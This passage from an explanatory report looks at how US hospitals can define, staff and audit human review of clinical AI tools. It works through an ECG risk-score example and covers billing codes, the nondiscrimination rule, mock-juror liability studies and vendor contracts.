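CHAI also has a tool for rating the risk of software before a hospital installs it, and one factor is human review. In the July slides, the risk on this factor is low if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts, medium if review is optional, and high if no provider reviews it. The rating doesn't measure whether reviewers catch errors. The radiologists in the mammography experiment looked at every scan and still failed to catch most of the wrong suggestions. CHAI (2026) describes the current version, released in September, as a starting point for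 fuller assessment, and a hospital that has measured its reviewers' catch rate should use that rate instead.

### What a role definition contains

A hospital can't assign roles for software it doesn't know it has, so the consultants at PYA recommend an inventory that includes AI built into the records system and tools that staff adopted without approval. Each tool then needs an internal owner, even if a vendor maintains it. For each clinical use, a workable definition settles eight things:

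- the task, the patients it covers, and the uses that are off limits;
- the reviewer, by post and qualification, and who covers when that person is away;
- what the reviewer must open before signing;
- how many minutes each review gets;
- the reviewer's authority to overrule the software;
- what goes into the record;
- who audits which cases, how often, and what result would prompt a change;
- who can switch the tool off, and how staff carry on without it.

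Hospitals will find it easier to write down a reviewer's authority than to uphold it in practice. Managers can take that authority away by threatening to discipline people who stray from an AI's estimates, as reportedly happened with nH Predict. Reviewers need to be able to disagree without asking permission or having a manager count their disagreements as poor performance.

Providers also need to choose carefully which roles to list. Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who helped write the playbooks, says in CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) that contributors made sure the text explicitly named nurses among those who should take part in governance. He also warns against turning time saved by AI into a heavier workload. Much like Appendix S, a definition that names only the physician leaves out the nurse who answers the software's alerts at night.

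### The duty to look for discrimination

One federal rule, Section 92.210 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, does require American providers to examine their tools. It implements the part of the Affordable Care Act that bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. As reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, the rule forbids providers and insurers to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". They have a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

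The rule covers AI and also tools that don't use it, such as a paper flowchart that nurses use for triage, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It also applies whether or not the FDA regulates the tool, so a hospital must consider decision support that no federal regulator has tested.

Providers had to comply with the identification and mitigation duties by 1 May 2025. By then the Department of Health and Human Services had reorganised and taken down several online compliance resources, and the American College of Radiology thought the department's enforcement intentions had become less clear. The regulation was still in force in the July 2026 text of eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024).

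Another part of the same department has removed a source of information that providers need. Makers of certified health records software had to disclose certain facts, known as source attributes, about their decision support tools, including whether a tool relied on race, sex or age. The department expected providers to learn from those disclosures when it wrote section 92.210 (DLA Piper, 2024). A rule published in October 2026 drops the requirement from 28 December, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The provider's duty hasn't changed, so a hospital now needs a contract that requires the vendor to disclose what goes into the tool.

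### An ECG that becomes a risk score

Several companies sell software that analyses an ordinary ECG for signs of heart disease that doctors usually find by other means. Tempus makes a program that looks for a low ejection fraction, which means the heart's main chamber pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors confirm the condition with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. A hospital might want to use such a program on outpatients.

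The software analyses a signal from medical equipment, so it does not meet the first of the FDA's four criteria and is a device, even if a cardiologist checks it carefully. The hospital needs to see the FDA authorisation and compare the authorised use with its own patients. A billing code does not replace the authorisation. Tempus' *CPT Coding for Assistive Algorithmic Electrocardiogram for Cardiac Dysfunction* (2024) states that it may list codes for procedures for which Tempus has no cleared product.

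The temporary code is 0764T if the program analyses an ECG taken at the same time, and 0765T if it analyses an older one. The AMA instructs billers to report 0764T with the ordinary ECG codes, and only once per tracing. Medicare paid hospitals $128.90 for either code in 2025 and set no price for physician offices. The rate for the payment group rose to $135.93 in 2026, according to the American College of Radiology's *CY2026 HOPPS Final Rule ACR Detailed Summary*. Patients generally owe 20% of an outpatient charge (Chen, 2026, *CMS CY 2027 OPPS*), or about $27 per score at the 2026 rate.

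#### Where the rules pull apart

The code's official wording describes the software as "assistive", so under Appendix S a physician must interpret and report its output. But the output is a risk score, which is LW Consulting's example of augmentative software, and the revised Appendix S no longer always calls for a separate report for augmentative software.

A hospital could therefore conclude that the same score needs a physician's report every time or only sometimes. Appendix S guides the people who write codes and doesn't tell hospitals how to bill, but a hospital that submits a claim asserts that it delivered the service the code describes. Until the CPT Panel rewords the code, having a physician interpret every score is safer.

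#### What the cardiologist can check

The cardiologist can't check the software's score against the ECG the way a radiologist can check a marked-up scan, because cardiologists can't reliably see a low ejection fraction in an ECG. That is also the reason to buy the software. No one meets the AMA's definition of a "qualified human" for this task, since that person would have to be able to do it unaided. The cardiologist can check that the tracing is clean and belongs to the right patient, but only the ultrasound shows whether the score was right.

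The cardiologist's task is to decide who needs the ultrasound. About two in five patients with a positive result have a low ejection fraction, according to Tempus' *How AI is impacting electrocardiography and ECG interpretation*, so most positives are false alarms. The company also says that doctors should still evaluate patients with a negative result as usual, so a breathless patient with a negative result still needs a scan.

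The hospital's role definition might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and limits | Suggests which adult outpatients need an ultrasound; never used in the emergency department or to rule out disease |
| Reviewer | The cardiologist reading ECGs that day, with a named deputy |
| Open before signing | The tracing, the score, current symptoms and earlier heart scans |
| Time | Three minutes a score |
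| Authority | May order or decline an ultrasound whatever the score |
| Record | The cardiologist's own reading, made before the score appears; the score; the decision; the reason if they differ |
| Audit | Quarterly: ultrasound results for positive scores, and a sample of signed reports |
| Off switch | The head of cardiology; ECG reading continues without the score |

#### Whether there is time

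The reviewer needs enough time each day to review every output. Suppose the hospital records 120 outpatient ECGs a day and runs the software on all of them. At three minutes each, the reviews take six hours. If the cardiologist has one hour set aside, each score gets 30 seconds, which isn't long enough to open the patient's earlier scans.

The hospital could ask the cardiologist to review only positive scores. If 10% were positive, the cardiologist would have 12 to review a day and could spend five minutes on each. On Tempus's figures, about five of those 12 patients would have the condition. But nobody would interpret the other 108 scores, which the hospital would still bill under a code that describes assistive software. How the conflict between the code and Appendix S is resolved therefore makes a difference of five hours to a cardiologist's day.

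Running the software less often is a better answer. At three minutes each, a cardiologist can review 20 scores in an hour. Medicare generally requires the treating practitioner to order a diagnostic test, so doctors could order the analysis for patients whose age or history gives them a reason to. If all 20 patients were on Medicare, the hospital would earn about $2,700 a day at the 2026 rate, compared with $16,300 for running it on everyone. That difference gives the hospital a reason to keep the cardiologist's reviews short, so someone outside the department's budget should check the arithmetic.

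#### What the audit would find

Over 60 working days, the hospital would produce 1,200 scores. If 120 were positive and all of those patients had an ultrasound, about 48 should have the condition. If only 24 did, the software might be working badly on these patients, or doctors might be ordering it for people at too little risk. The share of positives that are correct falls when fewer of the people tested have the disease, even if the software performs as it did in the company's tests.

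Missed cases are harder to find because most patients with negative scores don't get a scan. The auditor can look up those who were scanned for another reason, but they are likely to be sicker than the rest. Comparing results by race, sex and age would help the hospital meet its duty under section 92.210, particularly if the program takes age or sex as an input. With 120 positives a quarter, some groups would have only a handful, so the hospital would need to combine a year or more of results.

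### When a doctor follows or rejects the advice

In an American malpractice case, the patient has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably careful clinician in the same field, and that this caused the harm. The software's advice is evidence of what a careful clinician would have done, but it doesn't set the standard by itself.

Suppose a man with swollen ankles and breathlessness gets a negative score from the software. His doctor skips the ultrasound, and he is later admitted with severe heart failure. The doctor relied on the score but ignored the symptoms and the maker's instructions, so the score would be a weak defence.

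Suppose a woman without symptoms gets a positive score, her doctor decides against a scan, and she collapses four months later. The decision may have been reasonable, because most patients with positive scores don't have the condition. But her lawyer will argue that an ultrasound is painless and that the software had prompted the doctor to consider one. The doctor would be in a much stronger position with a note written at the time that gave a reason for not scanning, such as a normal scan six weeks earlier.

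Doctors may therefore feel safer accepting every positive score, even when they think it's wrong. Partly for this reason, the AMA has called for legal protection for physicians who reject AI advice. If most cardiologists came to use such software, a patient might also argue that a doctor who didn't run it was negligent.

### What mock jurors decided

Researchers have tested how the public judges these cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which participants judged whether a radiologist was liable for missing a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that the participants were 1,334 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five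 versions of the case. One didn't mention AI, and the other four varied whether the software had also missed the problem and whether participants learned how often it was wrong.

When the software had found the brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells such software. Participants were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the software, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. They also judged a radiologist who had disagreed with it less harshly if they were told its error rate, AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports. The ECG cardiologist would therefore want a jury to hear that three in five positive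 scores are false alarms.

The same team then tested whether the order of work matters, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. All 282 participants read about a patient whose radiologist missed a brain bleed that the software had flagged. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the software had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it alone and then again with the software's result. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

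The radiologist made the same error in both versions, and the patient suffered the same harm. Reading the scan twice made the radiologist look more careful, but that doesn't show that reading twice catches more bleeds. The dermatology doctors also answered before seeing the software's advice, and some still gave up correct answers because of it. A hospital should record the first reading for its auditors, but it should expect more legal protection than clinical benefit from the practice.

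These experiments are only a rough guide to real trials. Participants read short descriptions, without the expert witnesses, judge's instructions and group deliberation of a real case. They also judged only the radiologist, so the results can't show how a jury would divide the blame if the hospital and the software company were defendants too.

### The hospital's duty

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the clinicians it employs. In many states it also has duties of its own, such as choosing competent staff, maintaining equipment and having sensible policies. A patient could argue that the hospital bought the ECG software without checking that it suited its patients, ignored reports of errors, or gave the cardiologist 30 seconds for a task that takes three minutes.

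Courts often let patients use accreditation standards as evidence of what a careful hospital does. The Joint Commission's AI guidance is voluntary, but a patient's lawyer could still ask why a hospital the Commission accredits had no process for monitoring its AI tools when the guidance recommended one.

A written role definition can also hurt a hospital that doesn't follow it. If the hospital commits in writing to three minutes of review per score and the software's log shows 30 seconds, the patient's lawyer has most of the evidence needed for a case. Some hospitals may respond by keeping the document vague, but this leaves the reviewer without instructions, and the log still shows how long each review took. It makes more sense for a hospital to commit only to the review time it can staff.

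### The developer's liability

A patient can also sue the maker, usually by arguing that the product was defectively designed or that the company failed to warn of a known risk. Having a doctor in the loop helps the company against a failure-to-warn claim, because in most American states the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Tempus's statement that a negative result doesn't end the evaluation is useful clinical advice, and it would also help the company in court.

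Whether patients can sue a device's maker also depends on how the FDA reviewed the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that had passed premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. Most AI devices take the easier clearance route, which generally leaves patients free to sue. Makers of non-device decision support also lack the protection of *Riegel*.

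There is little case law on clinical AI, and the best-known rulings address other issues. The orders in the nH Predict case concern an insurer's contract. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that the design of a hospital's ordering software had contributed to a patient's brain injury, but that software was not AI. In a 2025 pretrial ruling, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a non-medical companion chatbot to proceed, treating the app as a product for that purpose. The last two rulings suggest that a company can't assume its software is outside product liability law, though neither decided who was at fault.

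European law is clearer on this point. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product for liability purposes. It covers products that go on the market after that date.

### Contracts that move the cost

Hospitals and vendors can agree in advance who will pay if a patient is harmed. A vendor's standard contract may cap its liability at a year's fees, or require the hospital to cover claims arising from the software's use. If the hospital pays $60,000 a year for the ECG program and settles a patient's claim for $2 million, a vendor with that cap would reimburse at most 3% of the settlement, even if a faulty update had caused the error.

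A contract like this binds only the hospital and the vendor, so the patient can still sue both. Patients who use a company's service directly may have agreed to its terms, as Doctronic's users in Utah did.

PYA recommends contract clauses that require the vendor to give notice of material changes to the software, let the hospital audit the vendor, and let the hospital leave if the risk becomes unacceptable. Notice is particularly important because an update can immediately make the hospital's earlier tests out of date. A large hospital group can insist on such terms, but CHAI acknowledges in its slides that community clinics have limited negotiating power. A small clinic may have to choose between a bad contract and no software. IDx accepted responsibility for its retinal software's mistakes, which shows that a vendor can offer better terms, at least for a narrow product that it has tested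 well.

### Whether the reviewer is there to take the blame

Critics of human oversight argue that it often protects the organisation more than the patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the overseer in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The ECG cardiologist fits this description fairly well. The cardiologist's name is on the report if something goes wrong, but the company chose the score at which the software raises a flag, managers decided how many patients to test, and the cardiologist can't see in the tracing what the software has detected.

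Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish arrangements in which a person only monitors the software, makes a single decision at the end, or works with it repeatedly. These arrangements differ greatly in safety and legal status, and the researchers argue that British and EU law concentrates on ones that may not achieve what lawmakers want. The cardiologist makes one decision at the end and can't check how the software's output would change if the patient's last scan had been normal.

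The reply is that care without a named person is worse. A patient who wants an explanation can ask a doctor, but not a committee or a vendor's help desk. A doctor whose licence is at stake also has a reason to refuse unsafe working arrangements. If nobody's name were on the report, the hospital could more easily add patients and would find it harder to learn who had noticed a problem.

This is a good argument for naming people, but not for naming only the reviewer. The cardiologist decides whether a patient gets an ultrasound and can fairly answer for that. The tool's owner should answer for its accuracy on the hospital's patients, and whoever sets the rota should answer for the time each review gets. If the role definition names all three, a cardiologist with 120 scores to read in an hour knows whom to tell, and a dated email to that person would be evidence of who knew about the problem.
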